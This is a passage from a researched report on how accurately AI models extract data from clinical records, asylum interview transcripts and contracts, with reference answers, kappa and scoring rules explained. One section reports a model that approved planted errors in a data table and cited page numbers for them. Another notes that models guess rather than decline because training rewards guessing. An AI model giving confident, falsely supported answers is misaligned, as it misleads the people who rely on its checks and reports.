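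The FDA's *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices*, issued in December 2025, is non-binding guidance that explains how the agency decides whether data are good enough for a regulatory decision. FDA staff expected companies to be ready to follow it from 17 February 2026. According to Orrick's *FDA Removes Significant Barrier to Using Real-World Evidence in Product Submissions* (2025), the agency will no longer always require identifiable records of individual patients, and its reviewers will judge the evidence case by case. The FDA also said it would consider a similar change for drugs.

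The change makes large databases easier to use, but a reviewer who doesn't receive the records can't compare a value extracted from free text with the note it came from. The decision therefore depends more on the company's own validation.

Rules for drug safety studies have become stricter. In March 2026, the FDA adopted ICH M14, an international guideline on studies that use real-world data to assess the safety of medicines. In a commentary, the vendor Castor (2026) interprets the guideline to mean that a company can't simply export health records and call them fit for purpose. IQVIA (2026) also reports that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026, which cover validation and transparency.

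### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses a language model to extract and summarise information from interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages. The summaries are prose, but they can omit or invent details just as an extracted table can. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024. Decision-makers logged 334 cases in the group with summaries and 95 in a comparison group. The group with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

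Technical specialists read all the summaries before any decision-maker saw them, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The 23 minutes therefore come from checked summaries and don't include the specialists' time. Even with these summaries, 23% of users, or about six of the 26 who answered the survey, were not fully confident in the information.

The evaluation found that decisions were of similar quality in both groups, but it does not give the size of the sample it reviewed. Participants reported their own times, and the Home Office chose the offices by availability. However, Norris (2026) says in *Asylum*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce reviewed and agreed the methods.

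Illingworth (2026) argues in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that a summary saves time on reviewing the transcript only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. The government replies that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. Norris adds that the tool can't be used to decide a claim, and that quality checks cover whether the decision-maker considered every document submitted.

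Illingworth's argument is too strong. People can read a long transcript faster when they already know the outline, and pilot users described the summary as a refresher. But they may also skim whatever the summary leaves out, and would then be likely to miss the same facts. The logged times fit both explanations. A better test would be to give decision-makers summaries with a known omission and check whether they still find the missing fact in the transcript.

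Caseworkers who read the transcript may still not check the summary against it, and Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, say they have no duty to do so. The pilot summaries made checking harder because they didn't cite the transcript, and some users said this was why the summaries saved them little time.

Work pressure makes skimming more likely. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, the borders inspector Tuckett (2026) found that managers had emphasised productivity much more than quality, and that the main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for over two years. The summarising tool can't explain the missed targets, because Tuckett gathered this evidence before it went into general use. But a finding that summaries left quality unchanged is less reassuring when quality was already below target.

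The tool became operational on 27 April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a campaign group's investigation, identifies the model as GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The Home Office has published no evaluation of a newer model. Specialists no longer screen every summary. Between April and July they checked 203, and 45 (22%) failed. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 30 of the 56 summaries sent to a second review failed there too. Those 30 are 15% of the original sample.

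Open Rights Group points out that both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the comparison is unreliable because the criteria differ. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. Under the Home Office's current rule, quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if it is not useful for orientation or scores badly on consistency. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score there can't make it fail. The claimant is the person most likely to notice such an omission, but never sees the summary.

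Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. The small share hardly affects the estimate of the failure rate. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true rate of first-review failures probably lies between 17% and 28%. But checking 203 summaries does not correct the others. If between 15% and 22% of the 70,000 were unfit, decision-makers received more than 10,000 unfit summaries in four months.

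The harm this does depends on how often a faulty summary changes a decision, which nobody has measured. Suppose a decision-maker's time costs £20 an hour, so the tool saves about £8 per case. If 15% of summaries are faulty and 1 in 100 of those leads to a wrong decision, the saving disappears once a wrong decision costs more than about £5,000. A wrongful refusal can lead to an appeal, a longer stay in public accommodation or the return of someone to danger. The pilot was far too small to rule out such a rate, because we would expect less than one wrong decision in 334 cases even if the specialists had left the faulty summaries in.

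The national figures also don't show whether the tool saves time. Open Rights Group calculated that monthly initial decisions since April were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases could all have caused these changes, and a saving of 23 minutes per case would be hard to detect in either figure.

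The borders inspector may now examine the tool. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the inspectorate asked Open Rights Group for more information while preparing next year's programme, but would not confirm any topic. The Home Office has promised updated evaluations. To show that the tool is safe as an aid, those evaluations would need to use summaries that no specialist has screened and count omissions as failures.

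## Who decides which answer is correct

Accuracy scores for extraction depend on how people define the right answer and how closely they require the model's answer to match it. For example, whether a Home Office summary passes depends partly on whether an omission counts as a failure.

### How reference answers are made

The easiest reference answers to obtain are those that staff have already entered into a database during routine work. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* used such records, which contained the errors one would expect from routine data entry.

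One trained annotator usually does better. In *RadOnc-GPT*, Holmes, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested a system based on GPT-4o that searches patient charts for signs that a cancer has returned. For head and neck cancer, the reference answers came from one abstractor with more than 15 years' experience, who took doubtful cases to a weekly meeting with an oncologist. But if only one person reads each chart, that person's mistakes go into the reference answers, and nobody knows how many there are.

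Two annotators working independently can catch many of each other's mistakes, because their disagreements show where to look again. They then settle the differences between themselves or ask a third person to decide. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) describes a comparison on 30 clinical trials in which two independent extractors made fewer errors than one extractor whose work a second person checked, but took 49 minutes longer on average.

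Models can also produce reference answers, or at least flag bad ones. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), five copies of a model audited the 1,047 test answers of MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations. At least four of the five flagged 279 answers (26.6%) as suspicious. A physician agreed with the model on all seven flagged answers he reviewed, but he had picked those seven himself. The researchers then recomputed the answers with models and had physicians adjudicate some of them.

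Models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that single models extracted about 80% of data correctly, and that GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus were right 94% of the time when they agreed. An answer key built from the answers these two older models agreed on would still have been wrong on about one answer in 17.

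Companies often combine human and model work. *From archive to resource* (2026) describes how curators at Bayer and Roche saw each extracted value with its supporting quotation and page number. This speeds up checking, but a curator who sees a plausible answer first may accept it too easily. The teams also refined their prompts on the same test reports until the curators had validated every item, so a score on those reports would probably overstate accuracy on new ones.

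### Inter-rater agreement and Cohen's kappa

Inter-rater agreement is how often two people working independently give the same answer. Suppose Ann and Ben each read 100 notes like the invented one about metoprolol and record whether the patient stopped the drug because of a side effect.

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: yes | 40 | 10 |
| Ann: no | 5 | 45 |

They agree on 85 notes, but they would agree on some even if they guessed. Ann answers yes for 50% of the notes and Ben for 45%. At those rates, random answers would both be yes 22.5% of the time (0.50 × 0.45) and both be no 27.5% of the time (0.50 × 0.55), which makes 50% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover:

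kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On a common scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

Now suppose the question is whether the patient has had a heart attack. Ann and Ben both answer yes for 2 notes and no for 83, Ann alone answers yes for 8, and Ben alone for 7. They again agree on 85 notes, but chance agreement is now about 83% and kappa is only 0.13. The low kappa is a reason for concern, because they agreed on only 2 of the 17 patients whom at least one of them flagged.

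Kappa can also make good results look bad. Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, asked models for the publication year of articles that all came out in 2025. The models were right at least 98.9% of the time, yet kappa was close to zero. When nearly every answer is the same, the agreement expected by chance is almost perfect, so a single mismatch can reduce kappa to about zero. The full table of answers is more informative than either accuracy or kappa alone.

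### How often trained people err or disagree

Trained people make many extraction errors. Mathes and colleagues reviewed six studies of data extraction for systematic reviews, in which researchers collect data from published trials. In one study, both inexperienced and experienced extractors got about a quarter of items wrong. Another team checked 27 published meta-analyses by re-extracting the data for two trials from each. In 63% of the meta-analyses, the result for at least one of the two trials was off by more than a set margin.

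Some of these errors were differences of opinion. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* compared reviews of the same eight hip replacement trials. Mathes and colleagues used their own review as the reference and reported that the other two had inaccurate numbers in 8% to 17% of cases, depending on the outcome, but differed over which result to select in 8% to 42%. A trial may report the same outcome at six months and at two years, and a reviewer can have good reasons for choosing either.

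*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies published between 1978 and 2008. People who copied data from patient charts got 6.57% of fields wrong on average, but the rate in individual studies ranged from 0.7% to 27.8%. Training reduces errors, and counting rules alone can change an error rate by a factor of two or more. In *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study*, a team with formal training and continuous quality checks had an error rate of 1.04% when it counted all fields and 2.57% when it counted only fields that contained data.

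In *Validating large language model–assisted data extraction from clinical notes* (van Koevorden, Aben and colleagues, 2026), two physicians extracted 29 categories of information from the records of 60 patients with head and neck cancer, 1,482 pages in all. The physicians disagreed on 29% of values. An open-source model did the same task, and six experts compared its output with the human consensus. Agreement ranged from 74% for pathology values to 90% for patient characteristics.

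The 29% is how often two physicians disagreed with each other, while the model's 10% to 26% is how often it departed from the consensus, so comparing the two doesn't show that the model did better. When two physicians disagree and the consensus adopts one of their answers, only one of them has departed from it. If that happened every time, the physicians departed from the consensus on 14.5% of values on average, which is within the model's range. They also had an advantage because the consensus came from people like them.

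Reviewers disagree much less often when reports clearly answer narrow questions. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate Data Extraction From Surgical Pathology Reports*, two reviewers gave the same answer to 999 of 1,008 questions about thyroid reports, and abstractors for a cardiac registry agreed 98% of the time.

An annotator's profession can also affect a model's measured accuracy. In *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, a radiation oncologist, a medical physicist and a model all gave the same answer in 78.8% of cases. The model matched only the oncologist in another 11.5% and only the physicist in 1.9%. It would therefore have scored about 90% against the oncologist's answers and 81% against the physicist's.

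### What "human-level" can mean

If one person's answers are the reference and that person is wrong in 10% of fields, a perfect model scores 90%, while a model that makes the same mistakes scores 100%. Calling a model "human-level" therefore requires some other comparison, and researchers have used several.

One way to judge a model's answers is to check whether it agrees with a person as often as a second person does. Medical Economics (2025) reports that Flatiron Health, a company that sells data on cancer patients, compares its models with a primary and a duplicate human abstractor. This shows whether the model could replace the second abstractor, but not whether either person was right.

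Another approach is to score people and models against a reference that neither produced. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) calls the performance of its system, otto-SR, "superhuman". Otto-SR used o3-mini-high to extract data and got 93.1% of 4,495 data points right, compared with 79.7% for graduate-level researchers. The reference came from blinded adjudication of the original reviews' data, so the result is good evidence that otto-SR beat those researchers. It doesn't show that the system would beat two experienced people who reconcile their answers.

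The "AI" side of a comparison sometimes includes a person. In *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a trial within six ongoing systematic reviews, a Claude model from 2023 or 2024 extracted the data and a person verified them. This process got 9.0% of 9,341 items wrong, compared with 11.0% for people working without a model. The two processes disagreed on 22.8% of items. Errors can account for at most 20 of those percentage points (9.0 plus 11.0), so on some items the two processes must have given different answers that were both acceptable.

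A claim of human-level accuracy can also refer to a summary statistic rather than individual answers. Clinical Research News' *LLMs Transform Clinical Trial Data Analysis with Human-Level Accuracy* (2025) reports that a Claude-based model and human abstractors produced nearly identical estimates of how long patients survived without their cancer progressing, across 14 types of cancer. These estimates can match even when many of the dates extracted for individual patients are wrong, as long as the errors cancel out.

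A model may perform as well as people on one field in a document but not on another. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* tested several models on 300 German radiology reports. All of them did about as well as people or better at recording which organs had metastases, but did worse than people at classifying how the cancer had responded to treatment.

### Scoring rules

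Even with a perfect reference, exact matching, tolerances and matching by meaning each hide something about how accurate the extraction is. Suppose the reference answer for the dose is "25 mg".

| Rule | What it accepts | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Only "25 mg" | Correct answers in another form, such as "25 milligrams" |
| Tolerance of 5% | Anything from 23.75 to 26.25 mg | Errors smaller than the margin |
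| Same meaning, judged by people | "25 milligrams" or "half a 50 mg tablet" | How lenient the judges were and how often they disagreed |
| Same meaning, judged by a model | Whatever the judging model considers equivalent | The judging model's own errors |

A serious error can count as correct even when the allowed margin looks small. Posta and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-32B to extract tumour sizes from Hungarian pathology reports. Of its answers, 83.5–85.3% were within 5 mm of the reference and 87.3–88.7% were within 10 mm. With the 10 mm margin, a 12 mm breast tumour recorded as 21 mm would count as correct, although the larger size belongs to a different stage.

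People who judge answers by meaning can be strict or lenient. Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, judged 173 values that Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, had extracted for the UK Health Security Agency. They rated 42% as accurate but 68% as acceptable, which allowed small mistakes that a human reviewer might make. For the outcomes each study measured, 1 of 24 answers was accurate and 12 were acceptable.

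Different rules within one study can also distort comparisons between data fields. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, found that Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, made no error in 92.4% of background items and 80.7% of outcome items. But a background item counted as error-free if about 80% of its information was right, while an outcome item needed every number to be right. The two human judges also agreed less often on outcome items (76% to 87%, depending on the model) than on background items (90% to 96%).

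Using a language model to judge answers is inexpensive, but the model may approve errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted mistakes in a table of extracted data and asked a model to check it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also failed to flag any of the misplaced values in two swapped columns and two swapped rows, and cited page numbers to support them.

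### Four models and 91 neuroimaging articles

A study by Sulaimanov and colleagues shows how much the scoring rule matters. On 2 February 2026, they asked four models to extract 22 variables from each of 91 articles about AI in brain imaging. The models received only the text and ran with their reasoning modes off. Three reviewers had agreed on the original reference answers. Two people then rechecked every value, and a third settled any disputes. The researchers scored the models by exact match after standardising some abbreviations and number formats.

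| Variables | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Sonar Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 56.4% | 52.1% | 51.3% | 46.5% |
| 7 simple categories | 89.3% | 88.9% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| 8 of medium complexity | 63.3% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 47.0% |
| 7 of high complexity | 15.5% | 12.2% | 8.5% | 2.7% |

The simple variables include the publication year and whether a study used an external dataset. The most complex ones include the sample size, the model architecture and the type of validation.

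All four models scored 0% on one complex variable, the main performance result. They had mostly found the right result but written it differently from the reference answer, for example as a decimal instead of a percentage, or with results for several patient groups where the reference had one. When the researchers accepted answers with the same meaning, the models scored between 89.0% and 97.8% on this variable. That correction would add only about four points to each overall score, because it affects one variable in 22. It would raise scores on the most complex variables much more, from 2.7–15.5% to about 15–30%.

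Sulaimanov and colleagues attribute the other low scores in this group to the need to use judgement and combine information from several sections of an article. But one of these variables is a yes-or-no question about whether the article clearly describes how it split its data, and the models scored between 3.3% and 31.9% on it. Guessing would have scored about 50%. The models scored between 1.1% and 3.3% on the type of validation, for which the schema lists only "internal" and "external". Poor judgement alone would rarely produce scores so far below chance. More likely, the models applied a different standard from the reviewers' or formatted their answers differently.

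The four models' scores also differed greatly. GPT 5.2 gave the right sample size for 4.4% of articles and Gemini for 57.1%. On the risk of data leakage, where information from the test data may have reached the model during training, GPT 5.2 scored 26.4% and Gemini 81.3%. All four were scored against the same reference answers, so errors in those answers can't easily explain such gaps, although differences in phrasing might.

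### Are low scores mostly the fault of the reference or the scoring?

If so, scores should rise sharply when researchers score the same outputs by meaning, or when experts recheck the answers without knowing which came from the model. The experts would also have to recheck some answers where the model and the reference agree, since both can be wrong in the same way.

Some reference answers are bad enough to support the objection. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), a set of questions about hospital records, an emergency physician rated only 44% of the audited reference answers fully correct and 29.5% outright wrong. When the automatic scorer had rejected a correct answer, the cause was a faulty reference answer 63% of the time. Holmes and colleagues had oncologists re-examine 48 cases in which their system disagreed with the reference. The reference was wrong in 30 cases and the system in 13, and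 the oncologists could not decide the other 5. For a bone complication of radiotherapy, the re-examination raised the system's measured accuracy from 84.5% to 95.2%.

But Holmes and colleagues rechecked only the disagreements, so the recheck could raise the score but not lower it. The system had agreed with the reference on 347 other patients. If both were wrong on 5% of those, that would add 17 errors, more than the 13 that the oncologists found.

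In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), most of the errors flagged by an automatic grader were real. The grader marked 78 of 1,664 answers as wrong. An oncologist judged 15 of the 78 to be correct, 15 to contain trivial errors and 48 to contain clinically significant ones. Accepting the oncologist's 15 corrections would raise accuracy from 95.3% to 96.2%.

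The thyroid study gives stronger evidence against the objection. Its two reviewers disagreed on only 9 questions, while the model disagreed with each of them on more than 100. Ambiguous questions could explain very few of the model's disagreements. In the radiation-oncology study, about 7.5% of the routine records were wrong. Even if every one of those errors had caused a mismatch, they would explain less than half of the 16.2% of answers that didn't match.

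Lenient scoring doesn't make a missing value correct. Oami and colleagues corrected their reference answers whenever they found a human mistake, yet Gemini 1.5 Pro still got only 27.8% of outcome items right. In the first session, about 96% of its errors on outcomes were omissions. Simmons and colleagues rejected nearly a third of the values they judged, even under their more lenient rule.

Strict scoring probably made the neuroimaging scores too low, but it is unlikely to account for the whole shortfall. Suppose scoring by meaning raised four variables that can be written in many ways (the journal, the model architecture, the definition of the reference standard and the main result) to 90% each. The overall scores would rise by 14 to 15 points, to about 61% for GPT 5.2 and 71% for Gemini. Much of the rest depends on judgements about matters such as the risk of data leakage. Sulaimanov and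 colleagues didn't record how often their reviewers disagreed about these, so it isn't clear how high a model could reasonably score.

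## Answers that are stated, interpreted or pieced together

How well a model does on a question depends largely on how directly the text answers it. Some answers are stated in the text and can be copied. Others require working out what the relevant words in the text mean for the question. Still others have to be pieced together from several documents, which may conflict.

The invented note requires all of these. It states the drug and the dose and implies the reason for stopping, but someone has to piece together the stop date. Suppose an earlier note dates the last visit to 2 February, and pharmacy records show that the patient collected the tablets on 6 February. The stop date, two weeks later, is 16 or 20 February, depending on which date treatment began. If a letter of 1 March from another clinic still lists metoprolol as a current drug, someone also has to conclude that the letter is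 out of date.

A model can misinterpret a chart by overlooking a negation ("no history of MI"), treating a suspicion as a diagnosis ("?MI 2019") or attributing a relative's illness to the patient. It can also misjudge what a term covers, even when the chart is clearly worded. The American College of Cardiology (2026) runs a registry of heart procedures that records whether the patient has had a previous heart attack. The correct answer is no if the only heart attack happened at a hospital that then transferred the patient, unless that hospital treated it by reopening or bypassing the blocked artery before the transfer. A model that answers yes for a transferred patient who received only drugs may have read the chart correctly but applied the wrong definition.

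How hard it is to extract an answer depends on the document as well as the question. If the question is whether a patient has had a heart attack, "Heart attack in 2019" on one patient's list of diagnoses answers it. Another patient's chart may list a heart attack but also contain a cardiologist's letter that rules it out.

### A test on unprocessed heart records

Matheson and colleagues compared such questions on real hospital records. In a pilot with three patients at one academic hospital, a model identified the documents that might contain the answer to each question. Experienced abstractors, whose job is to extract registry data, used the results to choose which types of document the model should receive for each question. The main phase applied their choices at a second hospital, to 25 patients and 232 questions from the College's registry. This produced 4,214 answers, because not every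 question applied to every patient.

The records were unprocessed and included doctors' and nurses' notes, imaging reports, discharge summaries and some structured data. Two certified abstractors answered every question independently before seeing the model's output, then settled their differences by discussion. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, answered the more complex questions, and Claude Haiku 3.5, from 2024, answered the simpler ones. Each prompt contained the registry's definition of the question and an instruction to decline if the model wasn't confident.

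The abstractors had also sorted the questions into six categories by how much clinical reasoning they required. The table covers the 157 questions with at least 20 answers.

| Category | Questions | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication or event flag | 62 | 96.1% | 78% and 100% |
| Yes-or-no clinical condition | 41 | 94.9% | 68% and 100% |
| Administrative detail | 18 | 93.7% | 48% and 100% |
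| Measurement | 10 | 90.1% | 72% and 100% |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 76.6% | 12% and 100% |
| Event timing | 4 | 62.0% | 20% and 88% |

A flag records whether the patient received a certain drug or had a certain complication, which is usually clear from the chart. The model scored lowest on the reason for the visit to the catheter laboratory, where doctors examine and treat the heart's arteries. It got this right for 3 of the 25 patients. To answer, the model had to weigh symptoms, heart tracings, blood tests and the doctors' accounts, then choose from a coded list.

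Some questions were much harder than others in the same category. Hypertension and diabetes scored 100%, but history of heart attack scored 68%. Matheson and colleagues point to heart attacks that patients reported but nobody confirmed, and to signs on heart tracings that could be old or new. The registry's rule on transfers is another possible cause. Among the administrative details, the patient's surname scored 100% and what appears to be the admitting doctor's surname scored 48%. Doctors' names are easy to find in a chart, but the College lets each hospital decide which doctor counts as the admitting one. Weight scored 72% and height 92%, perhaps because weight changes during a hospital stay and staff record it repeatedly.

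The event-timing average is based on only four questions: arrival (20%), discharge (60%), the end of the procedure (80%) and its start (88%). The emergency desk, the ambulance crew and the ward may each record a different arrival time. The model also received the patient's entire record for three of these questions, but only selected types of document for most others. The amount of text may have lowered the scores, but it can't fully explain them, because the start of the procedure was one of the three and still scored 88%.

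With so few patients, the scores for single questions are imprecise. The model got 17 of 25 answers right for history of heart attack, so its true accuracy on that question could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 83%. For the reason for the visit, the range is about 4% to 30%, and even 30% is poor.

The model declined to answer only 1% of the time, and only 4.9% of the time on event timing, partly because training tends to reward guessing over giving no answer.

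Carta Healthcare conducted the study. Two of the four authors work for the company and the other two advise it. Its own abstractors produced the reference answers, so it has some interest in showing that people are more accurate than models. Still, the gap is wide: the abstractors agreed with each other about 98% of the time, so each probably disagreed with the final answer on about 1% of questions, compared with roughly 10% for the model.

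### Three averages from the same answers

Matheson and colleagues report three figures for overall accuracy, all correct.

| What counts equally | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each of the 4,214 answers | 89.6% |
| Each of the 232 questions | 84.0% |
| Each of the 157 questions with at least 20 answers | 91.5% |

The averages differ because some questions apply to few patients. In the first average, a question that applies to all 25 patients counts 25 times and one that applies to two patients counts twice. In the second, each question counts once. The third leaves out the rarer questions.

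The second and third figures imply that the 75 rarer questions averaged about 68%. Each had roughly five answers, so together they make up a third of the questions but less than a tenth of the answers.

To estimate how many entries in its next submission will be wrong, a hospital should use 89.6%, if its patients resemble those studied. To decide which questions to give a model, it needs the score for each question, and 84.0% summarizes those scores better. The 91.5% average would be misleading because it excludes many of the questions on which the model did worst.

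Questions that the document can't answer can also raise average accuracy. In *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries*, Lanz and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small language models to fill in a stroke registry's form from discharge summaries in five languages. Overall accuracy was 88%, but it was 95% on items with a default or unverifiable answer and 77% on patient-specific questions. Nearly two thirds of the answers in their dataset had no supporting passage in the summary. When the models received the correct passages, they got 95% of answers right, so finding the evidence caused more errors than drawing a conclusion from it.

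### Yes-or-no questions and longer lists

Models usually score higher on yes-or-no questions than on multiple choice. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models ten yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patients at a clinic for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. The models read only each patient's latest clinic note. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, was right 97.5% of the time, while three specialists averaged 96.2%. Seven of the models, all from 2024 or 2025, did not differ significantly from the specialists, who had an advantage because they had agreed on the reference answers themselves. "Human-level" therefore fairly describes the result on these ten questions.

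But Chen and colleagues had put a lot of work into the questions. The first version asked only whether the note explicitly stated that the patient had interstitial lung disease. The final version lists seven grounds for answering yes, including certain scan findings and two drugs, and four grounds for answering no. If parts of the note conflict, the model must follow the section with the doctor's assessment and plan. A specialist tested these rules on ten other patients' notes and revised them until every answer was right. Because simple prompts had performed poorly, people did much of the interpretation before the model saw the test notes.

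Yes-or-no questions can still be hard. Of the ten questions, accuracy was lowest on whether the patient's breathing symptoms had progressed, generally between 80% and 90%. In many notes, the patient was coughing more in one section and "clinically stable" in another, often because a doctor had copied text from an earlier note. The specialists also disagreed more about this question than about the others. An answer may therefore have to be pieced together even when there is only one document.

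Chen and colleagues also asked two models to choose among seven categories of lung disease. Gpt-oss-120b got 91.1% right and the smaller gpt-oss-20b 88.0%, compared with 97.5% and 97.0% on the yes-or-no questions. Correcting for random guessing, which succeeds more often on yes-or-no questions, narrows the larger model's gap only from 6.4 points to about 5.4. The prompt may explain more of the drop, because Chen and colleagues didn't refine the multiple-choice prompt as they had for the yes-or-no questions.

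The difference was larger in a study of neurosurgery patients. Černý, Májovský and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance in Structured Data Extraction*, gave 19 models the Czech-language records of 172 patients, with a median of 33 documents each, and asked them to extract 35 items. Accuracy reached 95% on yes-or-no items and was about 89% on numbers, 78% on short text and 75% on multiple choice. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, had the best overall score, 87.6%.

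Two people extracted the same items and agreed on 92.6% of them before settling on a consensus. Each therefore probably differed from that consensus on about 3.7% of items, compared with 12.4% for GPT-4.1. On whole records, the best model still made about three times as many errors as a trained person, although Černý and colleagues tested no model from 2026.

Having many possible values doesn't necessarily make a variable hard to extract, either. In *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, five models extracted eight variables for 5,939 patients with seven types of cancer. The best models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an F1 of around 0.8 on variables with few possible values, such as the tumour's grade and side of the body. They did only slightly worse on variables with many possible values, such as the part of the body where the cancer began. A report usually names that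 part, so the model mainly has to find the matching code.

### Contract clauses

Lawyers also find some answers stated in a contract and have to work out others. Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Good Clauses*, tested models on 26 fields in 24 public contracts. At least two lawyers reviewed each contract, and a senior lawyer resolved their disagreements. The table gives F1 for five of the fields.

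| Field | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 97.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Governing law | 92.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| Whether a party may leave without cause | 95.8% | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| Date of signing | 66.7% | 61.5% | 70.3% |
| Annual contract value | 25.0% | 47.6% | 43.5% |

The third field requires some legal interpretation, but a single clause is often enough to answer it. Annual value can require a calculation. If a contract sets a monthly fee, a price per unit and a minimum order, the reader has to decide which of these to include before calculating the total.

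The scoring rules probably lowered the results for dates and amounts, because the researchers didn't convert them to a common format. However, an answer also counted as correct if the passage the model quoted in support overlapped with the lawyers' passage, so differences in format can explain only part of the low scores. Lincoln and colleagues suspect that unclear field definitions also contributed, but they didn't measure how often the lawyers disagreed. They work for Onit, whose own contract model came first overall with an F1 of 84.2%, ahead of Gemini's 82.0%. With only 24 contracts, that lead could easily be due to chance.

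The earlier *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found an even wider spread. GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 of about 0.9 on parties and governing law, and close to zero on uncapped liability and joint ownership of intellectual property. A contract may cap liability in one clause and lift the cap for certain breaches in another, so a reader has to consider both. The scoring was strict here too, since an answer counted as a miss unless it covered the whole passage the annotators had marked.

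A model can also reach the right interpretation from the wrong material. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, on questions about renting a home in New South Wales. In the basic set-up, 82.3% of its answers matched the reference, but only 58.7% of its responses met all the researchers' criteria. Some of the failing responses relied on rules for a different kind of tenancy or cited a source that didn't support the claim. Others gave an answer when the model should have asked for a missing fact. The study used tenants' questions rather than fields in a schema, but an extracted value can also be right by luck, and the model may then get the next contract wrong.

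### Do the hardest questions have a right answer?

If experts can't agree on the answer to a question, a model's low score on it may reveal little about the model. Matheson and colleagues doubt that such disagreement explains the accuracy of 12% to 20% they found. If it did, they argue, the abstractors should have disagreed nearly as often as the model was wrong, but the abstractors agreed about 98% of the time.

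This argument is strong for the model's errors as a whole. The two abstractors disagreed on about 84 answers (two per cent of 4,214), while the model got about 380 wrong. Even if the model was wrong on every disputed answer, more than three quarters of its errors were on questions where both abstractors had independently given the same answer.

For the hardest questions, the argument is much weaker. The reason for the visit and the arrival time together account for only 50 answers, or 1.2% of the total. The abstractors could have disagreed about both questions for every patient and still agreed 98% of the time overall. Matheson and colleagues acknowledge that easy questions raise the agreement figure, but they didn't record agreement by category.

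In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues examined expert disagreement case by case. The task was to decide whether a passage from a French court decision applied a given article of the Civil Code without citing it. Two legal experts agreed on only 66.6% of 1,015 cases, and a third decided the rest. When the correct answer was no, a combination of four models wrongly answered yes in 14.3% of the disputed cases and 8.4% of the agreed ones.

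The models therefore made more errors where experts disagreed, but the difference was smaller than the paper's title suggests. Disputed cases accounted for two thirds of the wrong yes answers, but they also made up 56% of all cases where the correct answer was no. The models also made many mistakes where the first two experts had agreed. The models were mostly small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen cases that misled a stronger model, so the error rates don't carry over to current systems.

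Another possible explanation for the cardiac results is that the abstractors agreed because they shared a convention that the model never received. The College's current instruction for arrival time is to enter when the patient arrived at the facility, but it doesn't specify which record to trust if several conflict. Two trained abstractors might both know to take the earliest time, for example. The registry would then have a right answer, but neither the chart nor the prompt would contain the rule needed to choose it. Chen and colleagues put such a rule in their prompt when they told models which section of a conflicting note to follow.

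A more capable model may get better at finding and weighing the evidence, but it can't be expected to guess a local convention. To find out why a model gets a question wrong, researchers would have to record how often the abstractors agree on each question, write down the rules they use, and run the model again with those rules in the prompt. If accuracy on arrival time then rose from 20% to near the abstractors' level, the missing rule was the problem. If the abstractors disagreed on arrival time for most patients, the registry would need to define it more precisely before anyone could score a model on it.

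## Linking values into records

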